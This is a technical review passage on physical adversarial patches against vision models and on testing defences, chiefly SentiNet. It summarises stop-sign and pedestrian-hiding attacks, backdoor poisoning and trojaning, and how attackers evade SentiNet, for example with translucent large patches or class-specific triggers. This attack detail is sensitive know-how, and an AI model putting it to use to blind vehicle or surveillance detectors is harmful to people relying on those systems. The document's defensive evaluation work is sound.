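From half a metre, the iterative attack cut the number of signs detected by more than half. From 1.5 metres it had almost no effect, although YOLO detected only about 28 clean signs at that distance, a small sample for comparison. In a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running at two frames a second. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car that takes a majority vote over many frames would still stop.

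The experiment shows that perturbations computed for a single view tend to fail from other views. It doesn't show that all perturbations would, because none of the three methods had been optimized for more than one distance. The attack was also weaker than it could have been because it pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including those unrelated to stop signs, which the researchers acknowledged was not ideal. A smaller test with 30 signs suggested that coarser perturbations, computed against a sign classifier, might get round the problem. In that test, the fast method did more damage from further away. YOLO found 47% of the perturbed signs at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make an attack that works in most viewing conditions.

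Athalye and colleagues used Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) to make attacks that keep working as viewing conditions change. In simulation, they altered 1,000 images to make the classifier Inception v3 give each one a randomly chosen target label, then tested each image under 1,000 random combinations of scale, rotation, brightness, noise and position. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. The average for 200 simulated 3D objects was 83.4%, though some objects scored far lower. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times from all sides. Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

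| Printed object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

These results show that a change of angle is not always enough to defeat a physical attack. They are weaker evidence of what would happen on roads, because the attackers knew the network's parameters, controlled the whole surface of a small object and, as the range of $T$ suggests, designed for a nearly constant distance. The target was also a classifier, which doesn't have to find the object in a street scene first.

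Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the RP2 attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* and tested it on full-size stop signs. Its images $x_i$ include real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects. They tested each attack from 15 fixed camera positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side, though they tried angles above 30 degrees only at 5 feet. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier identified the clean sign correctly from the same position. They then filmed the signs from a car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

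| Attack | Classifier | Fixed positions | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster over the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti text | US signs | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

With 15 positions, each photograph accounts for almost 7 percentage points. The light varied between indoor and outdoor tests, but the researchers did not control it. More importantly, they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it.

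In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected to the cropping. A close crop, resized to a standard 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the test was supposed to vary. An object detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing. The team ran the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original photographs and videos, and both found the attacked signs about as well as the clean ones.

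That was a good reason not to apply the classifier results to object detectors. But the stickers had been computed against other networks, so the test measured whether they transferred to YOLO, not whether someone could design stickers for it. The cropping objection was also only partly right. When Eykholt and colleagues repeated their test with a partly random crop, the abstract-art stickers produced the label the attacker wanted 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, but the US classifier gave some wrong label 90% of the time and the German one 100%.

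By December the critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had built a working attack themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they optimized three stop-sign patterns on frames from 12 videos, adjusting each pattern's angle, size and brightness to match the sign in every frame. All three reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when pasted into videos. When printed, two worked only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, was more effective, although the researchers suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had helped in one sequence.

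In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box YOLO considers, so lowering it hides the sign wherever it appears. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimization, because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign changed position. They filmed the printed results starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away and continued until the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

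| Object detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (black-box) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

This showed that a printed pattern can hide a sign from an object detector while the camera moves. The exact rates are less certain, because each comes from roughly 210 to 250 frames of video and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The tables include no miss rate for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may not be due to the attack. Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only at 80% confidence or more, which makes misses more likely. The team also placed stickers on a wall and a cupboard to make YOLO report stop signs that weren't there. These were less consistent, working in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on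 the video. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reached a similar conclusion about Faster R-CNN with conspicuous changes to a stop sign.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would bother making such attacks on road signs. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is much easier, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This objection is fair for attacks that hide a sign from the detector, but weaker for attacks that need a particular wrong label or for a person who wants to walk past a camera without attracting human attention.

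### Measuring success across angles and distances

The stop-sign tests used a few positions and a few patterns, which makes it hard to compare attacks. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, proposed a single score, the mean attack success over transformations:

$$mAST=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta S_c(\phi)\,d\phi$$

$S_c(\phi)$ is the success rate of a patch with target label $c$ at angle or distance $\phi$. The integral averages it over the range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and the sum averages over the target labels in $C$. A score of 1 means every patch always worked at every angle or distance in the range.

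Lennon and colleagues computed patches for 15 target labels against a ResNet-50 classifier whose parameters they knew. They had sorted the labels into five easy, five medium and five hard targets based on early trials. They varied one kind of movement at a time, warped each patch to match, and pasted it into 320 test images at each setting. The table compares patches optimized for a single position with patches optimized over the widest range tested.

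| Movement | Range used in optimization | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning away from the camera | None | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Rotating in the picture plane | None | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 units | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| | 4 to 10 units | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Optimizing over a wide range helped in nearly every case, and helped most with rotation. A medium-target patch optimized without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright but failed as soon as it tilted. A patch optimized over all rotations had a lower peak success rate but succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, much like pattern B in the earlier example.

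Even optimized patches failed when turned too far from the camera. Success fell steeply at about 60 degrees, where a flat patch appears half as wide, and was almost always zero by 70 degrees. Because the test covered 90 degrees to each side, a patch that worked perfectly up to 60 degrees and never beyond would score only 0.67, so 0.52 is a better result than it seems. Athalye's turtle avoids this limit because some part of a solid object always faces the camera.

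Patches aimed at the hard target labels scored 0.20 at best, however wide the range. Someone testing a patch detector who happens to pick such a label will end up with weak attacks, even with EOT. The experiment leaves out printing, colour errors and lighting. Its score is also an average, so it can hide a narrow range of angles where a patch always works or always fails.

Simulators can add some of what pasting leaves out. A simulator benchmark such as PADetBench, which compares physical attacks on object detectors, can render the same scene with and without a pattern and change one condition at a time. APRICOT, a public set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, lacks that control but uses real cameras and real light. Each patch appears in about 17 photographs on average, so a patch detector that can't recognize one patch may miss a whole group of photographs. The patches are also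 fixed, and a patch computed for another network may have no effect on the model being protected, so evaluators should first check which photographs fool that model.

### Keeping patches effective as the scale changes

Recent work tries to design patterns that still work at a distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes patches made of small areas of uniform colour, which lose less than fine detail does when a camera pixel averages over them. At each step, the software groups similar neighbouring pixels into clusters and gives each cluster its average colour before testing the patch. The gradient passes back through the same averaging, so all the pixels in a cluster change together, and the software redraws the cluster borders as the colours change.

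They tested these patches as hiding attacks on YOLOv2, using the INRIA set of pictures of people. They took the detector's output on clean pictures as the correct answer, so the average precision (AP) without a patch is 100 by definition. A patch of random pixels lowered AP to 92.23, an earlier patch called AdvPatch lowered it to 24.97, and the two cluster-based patches lowered it to 22.23 and 16.28. Clustering a patch only after optimization gave 30.64, which was worse for the attacker than not clustering.

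Their physical test is useful to evaluators whatever attack they choose. In a laboratory with controlled light, they stood a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed each patch in the same place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, with a black screen and random noise as controls. The cluster-based patches usually lowered the person's detection score more than AdvPatch did. The effect tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps. In tests with real people, both kinds of patch worked only some of the time. The team did not report physical results against object detectors left out of the optimization because those results were too weak. Since the patches were displayed on a screen, even the successful results don't show how well they would work when printed.

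*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which attacks several stages of the object detector at once. One loss term lowers the confidence that a person is present, and another pushes the predicted box away from the real person. A third acts on the overlap between high-scoring boxes, which the detector uses to discard duplicates. An appearance term keeps the patch smooth, with medium average brightness and enough contrast. Random changes in brightness, noise, rotation, size and perspective serve as $T$. On the INRIA pictures, TriPatch lowered AP to 0.89 for YOLOv2, 6.95 for the much newer YOLOv9 and 28.40 for Faster R-CNN.

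For the physical test, volunteers wore a 24-centimetre printed patch at three distances and three angles, with 20 trials of each combination. Yan and colleagues report stronger results at 1 and 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and the most consistent results when the person faced the camera. With 20 trials, an attack with a true success rate of 80% could score from 60% to 95%, so small differences between positions could be due to chance. The distances are also short for surveillance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the patch is 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres but only 27 at 9 metres, the far end of Bagley's range. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that success with one camera or at one distance doesn't support strong claims about real use.

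Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Bagley and colleagues report an AP of 24.97 for YOLOv2 when attacked with AdvPatch, while Yan and colleagues report 5.66, even though both used the INRIA pictures and the same definition of AP. Differences in patch size or placement could explain the gap. Evaluators should therefore rerun older attacks in their own set-up instead of copying published scores.

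Changing light is the least tested of these conditions. Athalye and colleagues show three photographs of the turtle in very different light, all classified as a rifle. Eykholt and colleagues let the light vary without controlling it, Lennon and colleagues left it out, and Bagley and colleagues held it constant. Yan and colleagues varied the brightness during optimization, but their measured physical test varied only distance and angle. Showing that a patch works in changing light requires separate measurements, for example with the same patch and camera at several measured light levels.

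### Choosing between photographs, simulation and pasted patches

| Test method | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into image files | Low: no printing, and usually no real shading or camera effects | Exact, and easy to repeat | Very low; thousands of images in one run |
| Simulator | Medium: consistent shadows and perspective, but simulated materials and camera | Exact, one condition at a time | Building the scenes takes work; each extra picture is cheap |
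| Patch on a screen, filmed | Fairly high: real camera and distance, but no printing, and the screen emits light | Good in a laboratory | Equipment and space; changing the patch is quick |
| Printed patch, photographed | High, for the places and cameras used | Limited outdoors, where light and background change | High; each new patch needs printing and new photographs |

Digital tests and simulation are good for finding strong attacks, but photographs of printed patches are needed to confirm them. Two of Lu's three stop-sign patterns worked reliably in video files but only occasionally on paper. An evaluator can first paste patches into image files to find target labels that work, then use a simulator to find the angles and distances where each patch starts to fail. The printed patches should include some that work well within those limits and some near the edge, since a patch detector may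 behave differently on an attack that barely succeeds. At each position, the evaluator should also photograph the scene without a patch and with an ordinary printed picture of the same size, as controls like those of Shrestha and colleagues.

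## Running SentiNet step by step

SentiNet's pasting test is based on the idea that a region strong enough to decide one picture's label, whatever else is in the scene, should decide the label of other pictures too. Most ordinary objects can't do this. If someone pastes a small bird from a photograph into a street scene, the classifier will usually still label the scene as a street.

SentiNet relies mainly on the protected network to find and test regions, and it never trains on examples of attacks. Chou and colleagues designed it this way because attacks take too many forms to list in advance. A defender needs access to the network's internal layers, about 100 clean pictures to paste the regions into, and clean inputs for setting the threshold.

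### Proposing other labels

The saliency map for the predicted label often covers ordinary objects as well as the patch. To separate them later, SentiNet first looks for other objects in the picture. An algorithm called selective search splits the picture into many segments by grouping neighbouring pixels according to their patterns and edges. SentiNet classifies each segment and keeps the $k$ labels with the highest confidence that differ from the label of the whole picture. If a photograph of a dog contains a toaster patch, the model labels the whole picture "toaster" but may label a segment without the patch "terrier".

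Chou and colleagues recommend setting $k$ slightly above the usual number of labelled classes in a picture. ImageNet pictures have about 1.5 classes on average, so they used $k = 2$. If the segments are too small or too odd for the network to recognize, the list contains irrelevant labels and this step fails. An operator can spot this by checking whether the proposed labels have low confidence or refer to things that aren't in the picture.

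### Making the saliency map

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears in each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combined these maps into a saliency map for a chosen label $c$:

$$\alpha_n^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^n_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_n \alpha_n^c A^n\Big)$$

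Here $A^n$ is feature map $n$, with $Z$ cells, and $y^c$ is the network's score for the label before conversion to a probability. The weight $\alpha_n^c$ is how much the score would change, on average, if the value in one cell of that map rose slightly. The second formula adds up the weighted maps cell by cell, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

With only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with the values 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with the values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative cells because they probably belong to other labels. Without ReLU, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

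SentiNet turns the saliency map into a mask by keeping every cell with at least 15% of the highest value. In the example, the cut-off is 0.27. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same 15% to draw boxes around ordinary objects in ImageNet, so it was not chosen for patches. The method is rough. In their results, VGG-16 gave the wrong label for 30.38% of the pictures, and either the wrong label or a badly placed box for 56.51%, so the box was badly placed in more than a third of the pictures the model labelled correctly. A rough mask is less of a problem for SentiNet, which can still work if the mask contains most of the patch and not much else.

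The grid of the last convolutional layer limits how closely a mask can follow the edge of a patch. In VGG-16 this grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

### Subtracting the maps of other labels

SentiNet next makes a mask for each proposed label in the same way and subtracts each one from the mask for the predicted label. With $k = 2$, the candidate regions are the original mask and two reduced ones. In Chou's example from face recognition, the original mask covers the attacker's pattern and the person's face. Subtracting the mask for the face's own label leaves mainly the pattern.

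The subtraction can also delete the patch. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) retested SentiNet on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier and patches covering 5% to 7% of the picture. SentiNet detected only 73.04% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 7.66% of clean pictures. They attribute the missed attacks to the subtraction removing patches that lay where several labels' maps overlapped. This explanation is plausible, although they were comparing SentiNet with their own detector. Chou's algorithm reduces the risk by also keeping the original mask, so a version that tests only the reduced masks would lose this protection. To check for this, a defender can draw all three masks on pictures where the patch's position is known.

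### Pasting the region and the inert pattern

For each candidate region $r$, SentiNet computes two measures on a set $X$ of 100 clean test pictures:

$$F(r)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_r)=y\big]\qquad\qquad C(r)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{conf}(x_s)$$

$x_r$ is the test picture $x$ with the region pasted in, and $y$ is the label the network gave the suspect input. $F$ is therefore the share of test pictures that the network labels $y$ once the region is pasted in. $x_s$ is $x$ with an inert pattern, such as random noise or a checkerboard, in the same place and shape as the region. $C$ is the network's mean confidence in whatever label it gives these inert-pattern pictures.

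$C$ measures how much the region disturbs the network just by covering part of the test picture. A large region hides most of the picture, so the network has little to go on except the region's content. Replacing that content with noise removes it too, and the network's confidence drops. Confidence stays high when the region is small, because most of the picture is still visible.

The published algorithm leaves some choices open. Its pseudocode adds the results for all the regions into one pair of totals, while the text describes a result for each region. Scoring each region separately makes more sense, because a harmless region could otherwise dilute the effect of the patch. The pseudocode also seems to paste each region at its original position, but Chen and colleagues say SentiNet pastes it at random positions. They attribute many of the false alarms to this random placement, since the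 pasted region can cover the test picture's main object. Their own detector pastes the region where the test picture has the lowest saliency.

If the network has only a handful of labels, as with road signs, the defender should leave out test pictures that already have the suspect label $y$, because they will seem to be fooled even when the region has no effect. For example, if each of ten labels appears in ten of the 100 test pictures, a region with no effect will still seem to fool about ten. This hardly matters with ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

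### Drawing the boundary from clean pictures

To set the boundary between clean inputs and attacks, SentiNet runs the same procedure on clean inputs and plots each one with $C$ on the horizontal axis and $F$ on the vertical axis. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest point in each and fits a smooth curve to those points by least squares. Attacks tend to land near the top right, where a region fools the model on many pictures but covering the same area leaves the model's confidence high. SentiNet flags an input if its point lies above the curve at a distance greater than a threshold $d$.

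Chou and colleagues base $d$ on the clean points that fall outside the curve, but their pseudocode adds up distances for points below the curve and divides the sum by the number of all clean points. Even with the comparison corrected, dividing by all the points would make the threshold too low. If 5 of 100 clean points lie above the curve at an average distance of 0.04, dividing by 5 gives a threshold of 0.04, but dividing by 100 gives 0.002. With the lower threshold, SentiNet would flag almost every clean input above the curve.

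A defender can avoid the problem by setting aside some clean pictures and choosing the $d$ that gives an acceptable false alarm rate on them. This takes more than a few pictures, because even with no false alarms in 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Both measures should also run from 0 to 1, since a count from 0 to 100 would far outweigh the confidence when SentiNet computes the distance.

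### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The curve is $F = 1 - C^2$ and the threshold is $d = 0.05$.

| Suspect region | Share of the picture | Test pictures fooled | Mean confidence with noise instead | Height of the curve there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 6% | 94 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.28 | Flagged |
| Small bird | 5% | 4 of 100 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Passed |
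| Large bus | 60% | 88 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.94 | Passed |

If SentiNet only counted fooled pictures, it could hardly distinguish the patch from the bus. A limit of 50, for instance, would flag both. Confidence alone can't separate the patch from the bird, which covers about the same area. Using both measures, SentiNet can separate the patch from the other two. The patch's point is 0.39 from the nearest point on the curve, far more than the threshold, while the points for the bus and the bird lie below the curve.

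If the attacker enlarges the patch to the size of the bus, the patch might fool the model on 97 of the 100 pictures, with a mean confidence of 0.25 under noise. Its point is above the curve but only 0.03 from it, so SentiNet doesn't flag it. The larger patch is a stronger attack and is harder to distinguish from a large ordinary object.

### Results on digital attacks

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on one ordinary network and on two that an attacker had compromised before the defender received them, one poisoned and one trojaned. An attacker poisons a model by adding pictures to its training data that contain a chosen pattern, called a backdoor, and have the wrong label. The network learns to connect the pattern with that label. An attacker trojans a model after training by picking some of its internal neurons, computing a pattern that activates them strongly, called a trigger, and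 adjusting the network's weights so that the trigger produces the attacker's chosen label.

Both kinds of model work normally on clean pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the tampering. Tampering also doesn't take much data. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier attack that needed only 115 poisoned pictures and worked 86.3% of the time.

The trojaned network was a VGG-16 for face recognition. It identified people as the actor A.J. Buckley when the picture had a small square trigger in the bottom right corner. The poisoned network was a Faster R-CNN that classified stop signs with a yellow flower on them as warning signs. The ordinary network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which Chou and colleagues attacked with Brown's toaster patch covering about 25% of the picture. They calculated detection rates only over the pictures that fooled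 the network, and the table gives rates recalculated from their counts.

| Network and attack | Inert pattern | Pictures that fooled the network | Attacks caught | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recognition | Noise | 368 of 400 | 365 | 99.2% | 0.25% (1 of 400) |
| Trojaned face recognition | Checkerboard | 368 of 400 | 365 | 99.2% | 0.5% (2 of 400) |
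| Poisoned sign detector | Noise | 134 of 145 | 114 | 85.1% | 13.1% (19 of 145) |
| ImageNet, one patch | Noise | 338 of 400 | 333 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, two patches | Noise | 369 of 400 | 368 | 99.7% | 4.8% |

These are good results for a method that uses no prior examples of attacks, but the tests used only one pattern per network. The 400 pictures show that SentiNet can find the toaster patch against many backgrounds, but not how well it finds other patches. The toaster patch was also about four times as large as the ones on which Chen and colleagues measured 73.04%. Its size and the different network may explain part of the difference between the two results.

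Some of the paper's figures are mislabeled or inconsistent. The text uses "false negatives" for clean pictures that SentiNet flagged, which are false positives. For the sign detector, it reports 19 false alarms in 145 pictures as 14.8%. The correct rate is 13.1%, as in the results table, and 14.8% is roughly the share of attacks that SentiNet missed. With two patches, 368 of 369 is 99.7%, but the table lists 99.2%. The detection rate for the sign detector is 85.0% in one place and 85.5% in another.

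The shorter workshop version, which Chou and colleagues published in 2020, gives only an average detection rate of 96.22% and an average true negative rate (the share of clean inputs that pass) of 95.36%. These figures match the averages of the five rows above, which count the trojaned network twice, once for each inert pattern. They exclude a lower result for a printed patch on video. Counting the trojaned network once, using its result with the noise pattern, lowers the averages to about 95.5% and 94.3%.

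### Why the sign detector did worse

The probable cause, according to Chou and colleagues, is a coarser saliency map. To save time, they took the maps from a pooling layer that shrinks any region to a fixed grid. The grid had 16 by 16 cells in the face network but only 12 by 12 in the sign detector. Larger cells make the mask more likely to include parts of the sign around the flower. Those parts then go into the test pictures, where they can change both the number fooled and the confidence.

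They did not repeat the experiment with a finer map to test this, and other causes are possible. They had cropped the pictures to the stop signs, so the sign filled most of each picture. The mask for a clean sign may then cover most of a test picture too, which would produce false alarms even with a perfect map. The cropping also left the network no street scene to search, so the result is weak evidence of how SentiNet would perform on an object detector in normal use.

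### Finding the step that failed

When SentiNet misses a known attack, the defender can cut out the patch by hand and run only the pasting test on it. If the hand-cut patch fools the model on most of the test pictures and its point lies well above the curve, the fault is in the saliency map or the subtraction. If it fools the model on few pictures, the pattern doesn't work outside its original setting, and a better map won't help. If it fools the model on many pictures but the model's confidence is low when noise replaces the pattern, the patch is too large.

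Coarse maps are the easiest fault to see, because the masks look like blocks that don't match anything in the picture. *SLAP* (2020), a study of attacks that project light onto stop signs, describes an extreme case. The last convolutional layer in its two small sign classifiers has only 4 by 4 cells, so each cell covers a sixteenth of the picture. The masks were unusable, so the researchers replaced Grad-CAM with XRAI, which builds up salient regions at the picture's full resolution.

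Even with a finer grid, the map may not highlight the pattern. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) poisoned several networks with triggers of 30 by 30 pixels. In the convolutional networks, the most salient spot did not include the trigger even when the attack succeeded. SentiNet's mask might still have caught some of these triggers, because it covers everything above 15% of the maximum, but a pattern that changes the label won't necessarily stand out on the map.

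*SLAP* also reports results for an attack that covers much of the picture. Even with XRAI, SentiNet missed over 95% of the attacked frames overall, and their points lay among those of clean pictures. The figures for dim light (120 lux) are the most reliable, because the projection fooled the classifiers in at least 99.96% of those frames. SentiNet missed 93% to 95% of them. In the brightest test (600 lux), the projection fooled one classifier only 12.79% of the time, so many of the frames SentiNet let through may have been harmless.

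Chou and colleagues found the same limit with the toaster patch. As they enlarged it, confidence under the inert pattern fell. Once the patch covered more than about 35% of the picture, they could make it partly transparent so that its point dropped below the curve and it still fooled the network 90% of the time. They note that a picture of a real toaster of that size would also change the label, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack. SentiNet is still a poor choice for close crops, because an attacker could cover a whole sign.

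A patch made for one image changes the network's prediction on few test pictures, so it gets the same scores as a small harmless object. Chou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking at the network's internal activity as well as its output, but did not build such a version.

Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker can build the same weakness into a poisoned model. Their trigger is designed to work on only one class of object. They added pictures with the trigger to the training data, mislabelling those from the chosen class and labelling the others correctly, which taught the network to ignore the trigger on other classes. In one road-sign model, the trigger changed the classification of 98% of pictures from the chosen class and only 4.7% of the others. With 43 classes, a random set of 100 test pictures contains two or three from the chosen class, so the trigger should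 fool the model on only about seven of the 100.

Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet on 2,000 attacked and 2,000 clean pictures and gave it the exact position of the trigger. The attacked pictures still appeared among the clean ones at the bottom right of the plot. One possible remedy is to paste the region only into pictures of the class that the suspect input probably came from. Tang and colleagues tried something similar with STRIP, a detector that blends pictures. Even when they specified which class to use, STRIP falsely flagged 54.2% of clean road signs at a detection rate of 95%.

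Scattered stickers are a problem for SentiNet only if they must work together to fool the network. In the two-patch test, each toaster patch could fool the network alone, so finding either was enough, and SentiNet's masks covered both 97.4% of the time. Chou and colleagues still list separate patches among the attacks that may defeat SentiNet. A defender can recognize this failure when the mask covers only some of the stickers and the count of fooled pictures is low, but rises once the defender cuts out all the stickers by hand.

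Clean pictures that differ from what the camera normally captures put the curve in the wrong place. If the defender fits it to wide street scenes and then runs the detector on close-ups, large ordinary objects will raise false alarms. If the clean set contains many unusual close-ups, the curve may sit too high and let attacks through. Chen and colleagues' pasting test, a detector of the same type, had no false alarms on faces but a false alarm rate of up to 9.18% on a set of ten object classes, because the region it pasted sometimes contained a whole small object. A sudden rise in flags after someone moves the camera or changes the lens is a reason to collect new clean pictures and refit the curve.

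### Moving to vision transformers

Grad-CAM relies on feature maps, which many newer networks, such as vision transformers, don't have. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then mix information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In the standard design, an extra classification token collects the information the network uses to choose a label. ViT-B/16, a common model, uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 196 tokens plus the classification token.

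Grad-CAM can be applied to a transformer in many ways, as Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. The defender has to choose a layer, which numbers inside it to use, such as the tokens or the attention weights, and which output score to take the gradient of. Other choices are how to combine the layer's parallel attention calculations, what to do with the classification token, and how to arrange the remaining tokens back into a grid. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible versions for ViT-B/16 alone. Of the 175 papers they reviewed that used Grad-CAM or a similar method on transformers, only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that did.

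The choice can determine whether SentiNet works. For one picture of a dog, some versions highlighted the dog and others the background. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, because by then only the classification token affects the label. SentiNet would still produce a mask from such a map, because its cut-off is 15% of the highest value, however small that value is. It would then paste a meaningless region, and the attack would look like a clean input. A defender should therefore also set a minimum for the highest value.

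There is some evidence that a suitable map can work well. Subramanya and colleagues used a method called GradRollout on their transformers, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the label's score. They then covered the most salient spot with a black square and classified the picture again. The table shows the results. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a related defence called Februus, which uses Grad-CAM to find and remove the trigger instead of only reporting it.

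| Network | Type | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
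| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

The square greatly weakened the attack on all three transformers but did little for the convolutional networks. The two groups used different saliency methods as well as different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers are easier to protect. The test also favoured the defender, who knew the trigger's size and matched the square to it. It covers only the step of finding the region, not SentiNet's pasting test or its boundary.

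Those later steps need only pictures, labels and confidence scores, so they should work on a transformer without being redesigned. The defender would still have to check that the inert pattern has little effect on the new network, and fit a new curve to the network's results on clean pictures. The defender can choose a saliency method by pasting patches at known positions into spare pictures and measuring how often each method's mask covers them. This makes SentiNet slightly more dependent on known attacks, because the method that finds these patches best may not find others as well.

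## Other detectors that search for the patch

SentiNet recognizes a patch by its effect on other pictures, so it needs a predicted label, a saliency map and a patch that works in more than one scene. Other patch detectors don't need all three. Most examine the patch itself or the activity it causes inside the network. Many also cover the patch so that an object detector can find the objects the patch was hiding.

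### Sharp edges and high entropy

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), from 2019, relies on the strong local contrast of a typical patch. It measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours and smooths the areas where the differences are large. It needs no training, no examples of attacks and no access to the model.

LGS is weak against patches made with a total variation penalty. Attackers add this penalty so that a camera can still read the pattern, but it also reduces the differences that LGS measures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares existing defences and describes smoothing as too weak to remove such patches, so it covers the suspect areas completely instead.

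Jedi, from 2023, measures entropy, which is high when the pixel values in a small window are hard to predict:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with the value $v$. In a flat block of 4 by 4 pixels, all 16 pixels have the same value, so $H = -1\times\log_2 1 = 0$. In a noisy block with 16 different values, each has a share of 1/16, so $H = -16\times\tfrac{1}{16}\times\log_2\tfrac{1}{16} = 4$ bits. The table adds two harmless blocks with invented values.

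| Block of 16 pixels | Pixel values | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | All the same | 0 bits |
| Black text on white | 12 white, 4 black | 0.81 bits |
| Foliage | 8 shades, 2 pixels of each | 3 bits |
| Noisy patch | 16 different values | 4 bits |

A threshold of 3.5 bits would separate this patch from this foliage, but leaves with a few more shades would cross it. Text is less of a problem for entropy because it has few shades, but its hard edges can trigger LGS. The formula also ignores the order of the pixels, so a smooth ramp of 16 greys has 4 bits too. A two-dimensional version partly corrects this by pairing each pixel's grey level with the average of its neighbours and counting the pairs.

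Jedi computes the entropy in a sliding window and keeps the windows that exceed a threshold. The threshold depends on the image being checked and on statistics from clean images. Jedi discards scattered spots, because a patch is a connected area. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, then turns the remaining fragments into a complete mask. Jedi fills the masked area with a blend of the surrounding pixels, working inwards from the border.

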